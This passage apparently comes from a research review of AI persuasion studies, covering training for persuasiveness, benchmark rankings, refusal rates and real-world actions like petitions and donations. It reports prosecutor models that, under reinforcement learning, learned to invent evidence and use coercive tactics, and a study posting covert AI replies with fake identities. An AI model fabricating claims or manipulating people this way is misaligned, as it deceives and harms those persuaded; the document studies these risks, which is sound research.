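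### Two methods of training for persuasion

Neither comparison shows which part of the training mattered, or whether a developer could make a model more persuasive on purpose. In their second experiment, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried two ways to increase persuasiveness.

The first was supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's parameters so that it writes more like a set of examples. The researchers took their examples from the first experiment, leaving out conversations with the weaker models. For each conversation, they predicted the person's final opinion from the initial opinion, the issue, demographics and attitudes such as trust in AI. They kept the quarter of conversations in which people had moved furthest beyond the prediction. For example, a conversation would probably qualify if the person was expected to finish at 60 but finished at 80. This gave 9,270 training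 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o.

The second method used a reward model, which predicts how persuasive a reply will be. To build it, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations, each cut off at different points, to predict the final persuasive effect. They also trained it to predict the person's next reply and later ratings of the conversation, which helped prevent overfitting. In the new experiment, the persuader wrote 12 candidate replies at every turn, and the person saw only the one the reward model scored highest. The researchers count this as post-training, although it doesn't change the persuader's parameters.

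They tested both methods, alone and together, on two open models from Meta. The table gives persuasive effects in points.

| Model | Neither method | Imitation | Reward model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.93 | 6.72 | 8.97 | 9.07 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.64 | 7.81 | 9.76 | 9.93 |

Across the two models, selection by the reward model added 2.32 points (95% interval 1.89 to 2.75). Imitation added 0.26 (−0.17 to 0.69), which could easily be due to chance.

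### Why imitation added so little

Imitation may have failed because a conversation can succeed without being well argued. Some people change their minds easily, and some answer survey questions erratically. If conversations differed in true persuasiveness with a standard deviation of 3 points, and people's final opinions varied for other reasons with a standard deviation of 15, the top quarter of conversations by outcome would be only about 0.7 points more persuasive than average. A model that copied them perfectly would learn mostly from conversations with persuadable people.

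By contrast, imitation training made Dalmiere and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model more persuasive by 0.30 standard deviations. But they started from a very different model, which they had first trained on text from conspiracy websites so that it would stop refusing requests to persuade. Further training on arguments may partly have taught it to write an ordinary argument again, whereas the Llama models in the UK study had already learned to hold a normal conversation.

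They also trained on examples that hadn't been selected for persuasiveness, using an Anthropic dataset that pairs claims with arguments, some of which had persuaded few people. Only their last stage, preference optimisation, used information about success. They took pairs of arguments for the same claim and trained the model to favour the one that had changed more minds. This added just 0.03 standard deviations to the persuasive effect. The experiment was small enough to miss a modest gain, and the model may have had little left to learn from the pairs, which came from the same dataset as the earlier stage. Still, neither study found that copying the more successful examples helped much.

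### Smaller gains for developers' models

The reward model helped much less with models that their developers had already post-trained. Across the second and third experiments, it added 0.63 points (95% interval 0.21 to 1.05) to a starting effect of 9.8 points. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model would have less to choose between.

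A simple calculation shows why variety matters. If the persuasiveness of 12 candidate replies follows a bell curve, the expected gain from choosing the top-scoring one is:

gain ≈ 1.63 × *s* × *r*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the replies' true persuasiveness, and *r* is the correlation between their true persuasiveness and the reward model's scores. If *r* is 0.5 and *s* is 2 points, selection gains 1.6 points. If the replies are more alike and *s* is 0.5 points, selection gains 0.4 points with the same *r*.

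The results for individual models don't fit well with another possible explanation, that the developers' models were already near some limit on persuasion. In the third experiment, the reward model added 1.27 points to GPT-4.5 and 0.98 to the March 2025 GPT-4o, the two most persuasive models, but only 0.27 to the August 2024 GPT-4o. But these differences are imprecise, and in the second experiment the developers' models gained nothing on average (−0.08 points, with an interval from −1.05 to 0.88).

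The researchers think a reward model could do better than this, because in their experiments every candidate reply in a conversation followed the same randomly assigned strategy. If that strategy was storytelling, for instance, the reward model could pick the best story but couldn't switch to statistics.

### What a small model can do

With the reward model, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from about 6 points to 9. The August 2024 GPT-4o, which is estimated to have used about 50 times as much training compute, scored 8.55 in the same experiment. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues warn that people with limited compute could use such methods to build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on the largest commercial models.

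However, only the model writing the replies was small. The reward model choosing between them was a version of GPT-4o trained on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. Copying the method would require a capable reward model and similar data, which might be harder to get than an 8-billion-parameter model. The experiment doesn't show whether a small reward model would work as well.

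Size is therefore an unreliable sign of how persuasive a model is. A larger model will probably be more persuasive than a smaller one with the same post-training, but a small model isn't necessarily a weak persuader. Two versions of Llama 3.1 8B scored 5.9 and 9.0, and a regulator who looked only at parameters or training compute would see no difference between them.

Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, had already made a similar argument against laws that single out models by training compute, such as the EU's AI Act. They collected pairs of similar tweets, posted by the same company within 45 days of each other, in which one tweet got many more likes. After training on these pairs, smaller models outperformed models 13 to 100 times their size at making text more persuasive. This evidence is much weaker than the UK experiment's,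 because likes don't measure opinion change.

### Where the 51% comes from

*The levers of political persuasion* says in its abstract that post-training and prompting increased persuasiveness by "as much as 51% and 27% respectively". The 51% is the largest gain for any model and comes from adding the reward model to Llama 3.1 8B, which raised its effect from 5.93 to 8.97 points. The same method improved the 405-billion-parameter Llama by 28%, the two Llamas together by 32% and the developers' models by about 6%.

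The 27% for prompting is the average gain from the information prompt over the basic prompt across all three experiments, so the abstract compares the best result for post-training with an average result for prompting. Measured in points, the two Llamas gained about as much from the reward model (2.32) as models in general gained from the information prompt (2.29).

### Effects on claims and accuracy

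Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also measured how each method changed the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation and the share that were accurate.

| Method | Persuasive effect | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, open models | +2.32 points | +1.15 | −2.22 percentage points |
| Imitation, open models | +0.26 (not significant) | +0.42 | +4.89 percentage points |
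| Reward model, developers' models (third experiment) | +0.80 points | +0.32 (not significant) | −0.30 (not significant) |

The reward model made the open models more persuasive and slightly less accurate, while imitation made them more accurate but not detectably more persuasive. Imitation probably improved accuracy because most of the examples came from GPT-4o, which was fairly accurate in its August 2024 release. The last row shows that persuasion can increase without much loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell far more between the two GPT-4o releases, with the share of accurate claims 12.53 percentage points lower in the newer one.

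The extra claims explain only a small part of the reward model's benefit. People's sense of having learned something rose more clearly, by 3.28 points on a 100-point scale. Across prompts, each extra point on that scale went with about 0.39 points more persuasion, which would account for 1.3 points of the 2.32-point benefit. So the reward model may have chosen replies with facts that were more useful or better explained, as well as slightly more facts. But being persuaded may itself have raised people's ratings of how much they learned.

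### Training on simulated persuadees

Running tens of thousands of conversations with people is expensive, so several research groups train models on conversations with simulated people instead. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates different replies and training adjusts its parameters to favour those that earn a higher reward. The reward depends on how far the simulated person's belief moves.

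A reward given only at the end of a conversation doesn't show which of the model's replies helped. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates a reward after every turn. It uses three measurements taken from the scores that the simulated persuadee, a language model, assigns to possible next words. This avoids running a separate model to judge each reply.

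A persuader trained on one simulation may learn only what works on that simulation. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) varies the formulas that simulated persuadees use to update their beliefs. One formula lets a persuadee give too much or too little weight to new evidence and to its earlier belief. After training on this mixture, three small open models outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. However, the comparison used the same kinds of formulas as the training, so it doesn't show that the small models would persuade people better.

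Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, studied how such training changes the arguments themselves. They used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey, a London court, from 1674 to 1913. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and had three turns to convince a larger Qwen model, the juror, that the defendant was guilty. Because each case came with a fixed list of evidence, the researchers could check whether the prosecutor had invented any.

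Two prosecutor models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, were trained against a stubborn juror who began with a 10% belief in guilt. Before training, they raised that belief by 49 and 37 percentage points, respectively. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86 points, to about 96%. Over the same period, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

Nobody told the prosecutors to lie, but invented evidence tended to go with larger changes in the juror's belief, and the reward didn't distinguish it from honest argument. Training also made the models worse at recognising their own inventions as false, so some were probably errors rather than deliberate lies. Reinforcement learning can make a rare tactic common, whereas a reward model that chooses among 12 replies can only pick one the model would have written anyway. That may be one reason the reward model in the UK reduced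 accuracy so much less.

Effects on people would probably be smaller than these. The most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training in the UK experiments moved people who initially disagreed by 26.1 points. The trained prosecutors also used phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief", which might work on a model that has to report a number but seem strange to a human juror.

Wei and colleagues then tried to keep the prosecutors persuasive without the dishonesty. Instructions explaining which tactics were acceptable helped at first, but the prosecutors soon returned to the prohibited ones during training. Training them to detect invented claims made them nearly perfect at detection, but they used misleading and coercive tactics about as often as before. It worked better to subtract 0.3 from the reward for each such tactic, so that a tactic increased the reward only if it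 raised the juror's belief by more than 30 percentage points. This penalty cut the use of these tactics by more than half, but the prosecutors' persuasive effect grew by only about a quarter. When the researchers first trained the prosecutors on honest examples from GPT-5.4-mini, the penalty cut the use of these tactics by 60% to 72%, and the persuasive effect grew by 31% to 49%.

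## General capability scores

A general capability score measures how well a finished model does on tests of knowledge, reasoning or instruction-following, so unlike parameter count or training compute, it also reflects post-training. If these scores predicted persuasiveness, anyone could estimate a new model's persuasiveness from its test results, without recruiting thousands of people. The scores separate weak persuaders from strong ones fairly well, at least when the task is honest, but so far they have predicted very little among the strongest models.

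### Seven models and a campaign advert

Chen and colleagues compared seven commercial models in two experiments with 19,145 Americans. In the first, in August 2025, a computer assigned each of 12,988 people to one of two issues, and then to a chatbot or a control group. The chatbots argued that immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower college tuition that state residents pay, or that the US shouldn't raise its minimum wage to $15 an hour. The second experiment, in November, had 6,157 participants and used mostly newer models. Each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view.

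The table shows the increase, in percentage points, in the share of people who agree with the side the model argued for, averaged over a plain request to persuade and the information prompt.

| Experiment | Model | College tuition | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| August | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| August | GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| August | Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
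| November | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3 | 16.7 |
| November | GPT-5 | 15.8 | 14.5 |
| November | Gemini 3 | 15.2 | 13.6 |
| November | Grok 4 | 12.0 | 10.7 |

A Claude model came first on both issues in both experiments, and Grok 4 came last in three of the four comparisons. The gap between them is unlikely to be due to chance. On the minimum wage in November, the gap was 6.0 points, about three times its standard error. The GPT and Gemini models were too close to rank.

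Claude's first place in November depends on averaging the two prompts. GPT-5 was the most persuasive model with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the information prompt. GPT-5 also matched Claude when the two argued against the policies (11.9 and 11.8 points). All the models did better when arguing for the policies, but they were trying to persuade different people in each case, so the difference may be due more to the participants than to the models.

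Chen and colleagues also compared the August chatbots with campaign adverts. On tuition, the chatbots beat a real campaign video by about 7 points. On the minimum wage, a technical fault meant participants saw a blank page instead of the video, so the researchers moved them to the control group and used an estimate from an earlier experiment, in which a similar advert had shifted 9.7% of people. After the researchers reweighted that result to match their own participants, it fell to 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the average chatbot. The chatbots lead on either estimate, but the reweighting increases their lead from 3.9 points to 7.7.

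### Was greater capability the reason?

Chen and colleagues attribute the chatbots' lead over adverts to recent gains in general capability. An earlier experiment with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 found no such lead, but neither of the new experiments included an older model. Testing Claude 3.5 alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have measured the improvement directly.

The persuasiveness ranking doesn't fit a simple link with capability. Chen and colleagues cite xAI's report that Grok 4 answered 50.7% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. That was about twice the score of an OpenAI model released three months earlier, yet Grok 4 was the least persuasive of the seven models overall. Chen and colleagues didn't give all seven models the same capability test, so they couldn't measure the correlation between capability and persuasion. Seven models from four companies would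 also be too few to separate the effect of capability from other differences between the companies.

The results for Grok 4, which was tested in both experiments and can serve as a rough baseline, give some support to their conclusion. In August, Claude led Grok by 3.6 points on tuition and 3.2 on the minimum wage. In November, the newer Claude led it by 7.3 and 6.0. OpenAI's model went from level with Grok to 3.8 points ahead on both issues, and Google's lead grew by between 1 and 2 points, as one would expect if newer models persuade better. But all these comparisons depend on the same Grok results, so an unusually poor result for Grok in November would produce the same pattern. The participants also differed between the experiments, and the newer chatbots typically wrote more (757 words per conversation, up from 614).

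### Six models in longer conversations

The June 2026 experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues provide a second ranking. The researchers estimated separate persuasive effects on UK policy issues for Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. They describe Claude Opus 4.6 as the "consistently best-performing model" and chose it for their later experiment on charitable donations. Clark (2026) ranks both Claude models first in issue 462 of the AI research newsletter *Import AI*, followed by those from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes Claude, but the researchers' choice of Opus 4.6 also supports ranking it first.

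Two teams studying different issues in different countries both found a Claude model the most persuasive. Their findings aren't fully independent, because the June opinion experiments used only the information prompt, which had favoured Claude over OpenAI's models in the American experiments. Both results may show that Claude persuades best when told to argue with facts.

In the June ranking, Claude Opus 4.1 ranked above the newer GPT-5.4, so this ranking also gives little support to the idea that capability determines the order among strong models.

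### Nine automated tests

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so many researchers use automated tests, in which a language model plays the person being persuaded or judges the text. If these tests measured a single ability, the same models should score near the top on all of them. Dementaviciute and colleagues checked this in October 2026 by running nine published tests on the same fifteen models, which ranged from Mistral 7B, a small French model from 2023, to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

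The tests use different scales, so the researchers compared rankings with Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 when two tests rank the models in the same order, −1 when the orders are exact opposites, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Here is an invented example with five models.

| Model | Rank on test A | Rank on test B | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
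| Q | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| S | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| T | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 14. With *n* models and no ties, the formula is:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

This gives 1 − 84 ÷ 120, or 0.3. Five models make ten pairs, and the same model does better on both tests in six of them, compared with an average of five by chance.

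The real tests agreed slightly less than this. One of the nine, a debate in which the model defends a wrong answer, gave unstable results, partly because the researchers capped the length of its messages. Among the other eight, the average correlation between two tests was 0.25 (interval 0.00 to 0.50). Researchers often expect two measures of the same thing to correlate at 0.7 or higher. At 0.25, two tests would agree about 58% of the time on which of two models is more persuasive.

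The nine tests rank models differently, with seven different models coming first, and noise doesn't explain the disagreement. Splitting each test's items into random halves produced very similar rankings, with reliabilities between 0.82 and 0.99. Correcting for the remaining noise raised the average correlation between tests only to 0.29. Each test therefore measures something consistently, but the tests seem to measure different things.

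The average correlation was 0.35 among the ten, mostly smaller, models that the researchers ran on their own computers. It was 0.00 (95% interval −0.16 to 0.19) among the other five, which they call frontier models: Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5.

The interval around the 0.00 correlation understates its uncertainty, because it appears to reflect the choice of test items but not the choice of models. With only five models, moving one a few places in the ranking can change a correlation a lot. A different five might have given 0.2 or −0.2, though a value close to 0.7 would be surprising.

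### Which tests follow general capability

To measure capability, Dementaviciute and colleagues gave all fifteen models 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and the 541 prompts of IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions exactly. They expressed each result as the number of standard deviations above or below the fifteen-model average, then averaged each model's two results. For example, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B answered 70.3% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, 0.11 standard deviations above average, and followed 90.2% of the IFEval prompts, 0.71 above average. Its capability score is therefore 0.41.

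The last column of the table shows how closely each test's ranking follows the capability ranking.

| Test | What the model has to do | Type | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a claim about a social or political issue | Rational | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify preferring one argument to another | Rational | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade someone to eat less meat | Rational | 0.63 |
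| Rewrite Text | Make a human-written text more persuasive | Rational | 0.58 |
| MakeMeSay | Get someone to say a secret word without noticing | Manipulation | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant person into a harmless request | Rational | 0.50 |
| MakeMePay | Con someone out of money | Manipulation | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Convince someone of a false statement | Manipulation | −0.57 |

With fifteen models, a random ordering would produce a correlation between −0.52 and 0.52 about 95% of the time. The results for Benign Request and MakeMePay could therefore be due to chance, but the other six are probably real.

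More capable models tend to score at least somewhat higher on all five tests of rational persuasion, and these tests agree fairly well with each other (0.56 on average). The three manipulation tests show almost no agreement with each other (0.03) or with the rational tests (0.06). However, there are only eight tests, and the split between the two groups is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the eighteen groupings the researchers tried. The split also depends on some debatable labels. For example, Benign Request counts as rational because its goal is harmless, although its instructions offer the model fifteen manipulative strategies.

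Capability explains much of the correlation between the rational tests. To remove its influence, the researchers compared how far each model ranked above or below what its capability predicted on each test. Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat correlated at 0.56 before this adjustment and −0.01 after it, apparently because the only link between them was that generally capable models rank higher on both. Subjective Opinion correlates more strongly with the capability score than with any other persuasion test, so it may add little to what MMLU-Pro and IFEval already show about a model.

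In the 24-model experiment on people, the advantage of larger models shrank similarly after the researchers adjusted for task completion.

### Ability and willingness

The −0.57 for False Claim is mostly because more capable models decline to argue for false statements, not because they are worse at convincing people of them.

The test gives a model 120 questions, each with a wrong answer to promote. An invented example is that the Eiffel Tower stands in Rome. For each question, the model writes eleven short paragraphs, each using a different persuasion strategy. A simulated reader reads each paragraph and answers the question, and the model scores when the reader gives the wrong answer.

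GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. A program that searches for phrases like "I can't help with that" would miss these corrections. When both are counted as refusals, refusal rates ranged from 12% for LG's EXAONE to 84% for Claude Fable 5.1. Models that refused more often tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.81.

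The score on such a test is roughly a product:

score ≈ share of tasks attempted × success rate when attempting

When GPT-5.6 Sol did support the false claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, versus 63% for the median model. The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol with a hypothetical model that has the median success rate and declines as rarely as EXAONE. This comparison assumes that a model never persuades when it declines.

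| Model | Attempts | Success when attempting | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% | 91% | 33% |
| Hypothetical model | 88% | 63% | 55% |

The hypothetical model scores higher overall, although GPT-5.6 Sol is more persuasive whenever it argues for the false claim. When Dementaviciute and colleagues scored only the paragraphs that supported the false claim, the ranking changed completely. More capable models moved to the top, and the test's average correlation with the other tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38.

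The adjusted ranking also has a weakness, because the models don't all support the same false claims. They may be more likely to support plausible ones, which are also easier to argue for convincingly. GPT-5.6 Sol's 91% is based on about a third of its paragraphs, while EXAONE argued for nearly every claim. It would be fairer to compare the models only on questions that all of them attempted, if there are enough.

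Outright refusals also affect scores on other tests. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay and nearly every episode of MakeMePay. It ranked in the top two on four of the five rational tests and in the bottom two on all three manipulation tests. Leaving out refused and empty attempts raised the average correlation between tests from 0.25 to 0.34, but more than half of that increase came from excluding Claude's MakeMeSay refusals.

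Whether a refusal should count as zero depends on what the tester wants to know. Counting it as zero shows what the public would get from the released model, while excluding it gives a better idea of what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards. A regulator who sees only a low overall score can't tell whether the model manipulates poorly or manipulates well but usually refuses. Developers can find out by testing the model before its final safety training, which outsiders usually can't do.

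Other researchers measure only whether models are willing to persuade, not whether they would succeed. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, tests whether models try to persuade people to do things like commit a crime. Newer GPT and Claude models tried less often than earlier ones, but newer Google Gemini models tried more often. Willingness therefore doesn't simply fall as models become more capable. It depends on what each developer trains its models to refuse.

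Experiments on people have mostly avoided this problem by using ordinary political issues. In Chen and colleagues' two experiments, the chatbots almost always argued as instructed, so the rankings should reflect ability. The researchers mention only one conversation in which Claude discussed both sides instead. On conspiracy theories, GPT-5.2 usually declined or argued the other way, so a ranking would again mix ability with willingness to argue the assigned side.

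A model's measured persuasiveness depends on what the tester allows. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes two comparisons of GPT-4o with human users of a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds. GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile when OpenAI had contractors rate its arguments, and at the 98th when researchers in Zurich secretly posted its replies on the forum. The Zurich replies included invented identities, such as a trauma counsellor, which a laboratory test would normally rule out. The two percentiles also measure different things, since the first is based on ratings and the second on people saying their minds had changed.

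### What a simulated persuadee can miss

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini played the persuadee in seven of the nine automated tests. Dementaviciute and colleagues repeated two of these with a small Claude model instead, and the rankings of the fifteen models stayed similar, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.83. This suggests that the rankings don't depend much on which of the two models plays the persuadee, but it doesn't show that people would respond the same way, because two language models can share the same blind spots.

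*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared models with people directly, using posts from the same Reddit forum. Posters there explain an opinion, then mark any reply that changed their view. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one reply that changed the poster's view and another to the same post that didn't. They then told eight language models to imagine being the poster and asked whether each reply had changed their view.

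They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for lucky guesses:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Half of the replies had worked, so a model that guessed at random would match the real posters 50% of the time and get a kappa of 0. The best model, GPT-5.5, matched them 58.9% of the time (kappa 0.178), and the worst, GPT-4o mini, matched them about 54% of the time (kappa 0.079). The models agreed with each other considerably more than any of them agreed with the posters.

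A simulated persuadee may still be useful for ranking persuaders despite low agreement on single replies. Each label records one stranger's reaction on one day, and another person might do little better than 59% at guessing it, though Chen, Chen and Li didn't test this. If the simulated persuadee's mistakes were random, they would also largely cancel out over hundreds of conversations.

There is some evidence of mistakes that always favour the same kind of text, and these would not cancel out. The researchers estimated how several features of a reply changed the odds of persuading people and models. An odds ratio above 1 means that replies with more of the feature tended to be more persuasive.

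| Feature of the reply | Odds ratio, people | Odds ratio, models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to other pages | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Words that don't appear in the original post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definite wording, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Inclusive wording, such as "we" | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |

People and models both responded to length and links. But people were more often persuaded by replies that introduced something new, while models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. A test that uses a model to play the person being persuaded could therefore underrate a persuader that makes new arguments and overrate one that mostly rephrases what the other side said.

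The researchers also report that models give too little weight to emotional appeals. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded 42% of the real posters but only 24% of the simulated ones. Only about 60 replies (1%) were of this kind, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

When a model simulates the person being persuaded, the wording of its instructions can affect the result more than anything in the reply. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies when it played the original poster, but only about 20% when asked to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer. All eight models were harder to persuade as observers. So a persuasion score from this kind of simulation is a poor guide to how many people a model would convince, even if it ranks models correctly.

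A model that judges texts can also miss whether they change people's minds. In the Rationale test, GPT-4o picks the more persuasive of two texts, and it agreed with human judges 77% of the time. But those judges were choosing the text that seemed more persuasive, and they didn't have to change their own minds to choose it.

### Telling weak models from strong ones

A very low capability score is a good reason to expect weak persuasion. The smallest models rank near the bottom in most automated tests of persuasion, and one of them, Mistral 7B, also had low capability scores. It followed only 49% of the IFEval prompts and answered 29% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly. A model that doesn't follow half of its instructions will often fail to argue for the assigned side, and a model with little knowledge will struggle to support its arguments. Experiments on people support the same conclusion,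 although they measured model size and training compute instead of test scores.

There are two exceptions. On tasks that capable models decline, a weaker model can easily do more harm because it complies. Training for persuasion can also make a model much more persuasive than its general capability would suggest. The 8-billion-parameter model that Dalmiere and colleagues trained on persuasive arguments changed attitudes about three times as much as GPT-4, although GPT-4 is much more capable in general.

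### Ranking the strongest models

General capability scores can't predict how the strongest models rank in persuasiveness if those models score almost the same. In the October comparison, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 had capability scores of 1.15, 1.10 and 1.08. On MMLU-Pro they were within one percentage point of each other, which is three questions out of 300. The full set of fifteen models ranged from −2.17 to 1.15, and most of the correlation between capability and persuasion comes from that wide range. Harder tests might separate the top three, but they wouldn't necessarily predict persuasion.

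Ranking strong models through experiments on people requires very large samples. If people's final opinions have an unexplained spread of 15 points, as in the adjusted example in the first section, an experiment needs about 900 people per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two models. For a 1-point difference, it needs about 3,500 per model.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3 235B in an experiment on AI shopping advice, and the observed ranking of the models changed with their instructions. Under one set of instructions, Claude was 20.3 points ahead of GPT-5.2 (95% interval 5.3 to 35.4), which could have looked like a clear win if no other set had been tested. Under another set, Claude was 4.4 points behind. Gemini was 16.5 points behind Claude under one set and 8.1 points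 ahead under another. After correction for the number of comparisons, none of the differences was statistically significant.

The best-supported claim about strong models is that Claude models from 2025 and early 2026 were somewhat more persuasive than their rivals on political issues, at least when instructed to use facts. The evidence that Grok 4 trailed the others in 2025 is also fairly good. Neither result helps much in predicting how persuasive later releases will be, because a company can change a model's persuasiveness by several points through post-training alone. Published studies also lag well behind the models in use, according to Linch.

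Automated tests can keep up with new releases, but nobody yet knows which of them, if any, would rank strong models in the same order as experiments on people. None of the fifteen models in the October comparison is among the thirteen that Chen, Kalla and Le, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, tested in these experiments. Running the nine tests on those thirteen would show whether any of them also ranks Claude first and Grok 4 near the bottom.

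## Actions, lasting change and everyday use

Nearly all the experiments so far measured opinions on a survey scale a few minutes after the persuasion ended. A campaigner or a fraudster usually wants an action, such as a signature, a payment or a vote weeks later. There is much less evidence about these outcomes, and some of it doesn't fit the finding that facts persuade best.

### Signing a petition

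*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people in the UK could sign a real petition. Participants talked to a chatbot for about seven minutes, and a control group chatted with one about a neutral topic such as recycling. The petitions covered causes such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition, and the researchers counted only those who finished this process.

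The conversation raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, with 8,000 participants, and by 19.7 points in the second, with 9,950. It had smaller effects on other actions. In the first experiment, it led people to give the petition's sponsor 8p more from a bonus of between 50p and £4. In the second, people also chose which charity would receive 25p, and the conversation raised the share who chose the sponsor by 6.1 points.

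The conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between effects on support for the petition and effects on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt. In the second, it was 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Neither correlation differs significantly from zero, but with so few conditions the 95% intervals are wide (about −0.5 to 0.5 and −0.6 to 0.8), so a moderate link could exist.

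The results for facts are more informative. Both experiments included a prompt telling the model to supply facts and evidence about the issue, like the information prompt in the earlier UK experiments.

| Outcome | Facts about the issue | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the petition, first experiment | +0.20 standard deviations | +0.07 |
| Signing, first experiment | +12 points | +13 points |
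| Signing, second experiment | +16 points | +20 points |

How much people said they had learned also strongly predicted changes in support (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85) but didn't predict signing (−0.15 and −0.16).

Facts still increased signing by 16 percentage points, but they had no advantage over the alternatives, which included helping people plan when and how to act (+21.2 points) and leading them through a series of small commitments (+20.6). A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies had the largest effect, at 23.7 points. Roughly a third of the variation between the eight strategies is probably due to chance, because a test for differences between them gave a statistic of 22.4, and chance alone would produce about 7.

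An exploratory analysis suggests why effects on opinion and action might differ. The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, but increased signing mostly among people who did. Someone who opposes electoral reform may need reasons to change their mind, while a supporter who hasn't signed may only need a prompt to sign. If so, a test that measures only opinion change would miss much of what an AI could do for a campaign trying to mobilise its supporters.

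### Facts about an issue or facts about an action

In a later donation experiment, however, a model instructed to use facts was very effective. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers talk to people who could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

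| Persuader | Extra share of the £1 donated, compared with a neutral chat | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.3 points | 16.6 to 26.0 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.6 points | 1.5 to 11.6 |

Claude's instructions were to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve, such as "£1 pays for a day's meals" (an invented figure). Someone who already cares about hungry children may find this more useful than a fact about the issue, such as "Millions of children are short of food."

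For actions, the evidence that the kind of information matters more than the amount is incomplete. Claude used only one strategy in the donation experiment, so it wasn't compared with a version that gave facts about child poverty or one that gave fewer facts. The petition experiment did compare facts about impact with facts about the issue. Facts about impact ranked below the three strategies already mentioned, so their effect on signing was at most 20.6 points, no more than 4.4 points above that of facts about the issue.

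People's ratings don't settle the question either. They rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven mechanisms the researchers asked about, and the largest gaps were for making a plan and building up commitments, not for information about impact. But here, too, people may have rated Claude higher partly because it had persuaded them. A better test would keep the number of facts the same and randomly vary whether they concern the issue or the action.

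The gifts were also only a fraction of a pound, and Linch argues that the experiment overstates its results because such small gifts may not reflect real decisions about giving. Participants gave from a bonus that a researcher had just paid them, whereas the canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each, without such a bonus.

Other studies also find that either belief or action can change without the other. In an experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), AI advisers shared more facts than human ones and seemed more convincing, but people's donations were the same with either adviser or with none. Advisers may have less effect than fundraisers because they don't all encourage the same choice. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) found nearly the reverse in a survey of about 4,000 Americans. Some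 chatted about inflation for up to five minutes with an AI, which mostly advised them to cut back on spending. The chat changed how their expectations affected their spending but left their understanding of economics largely unchanged.

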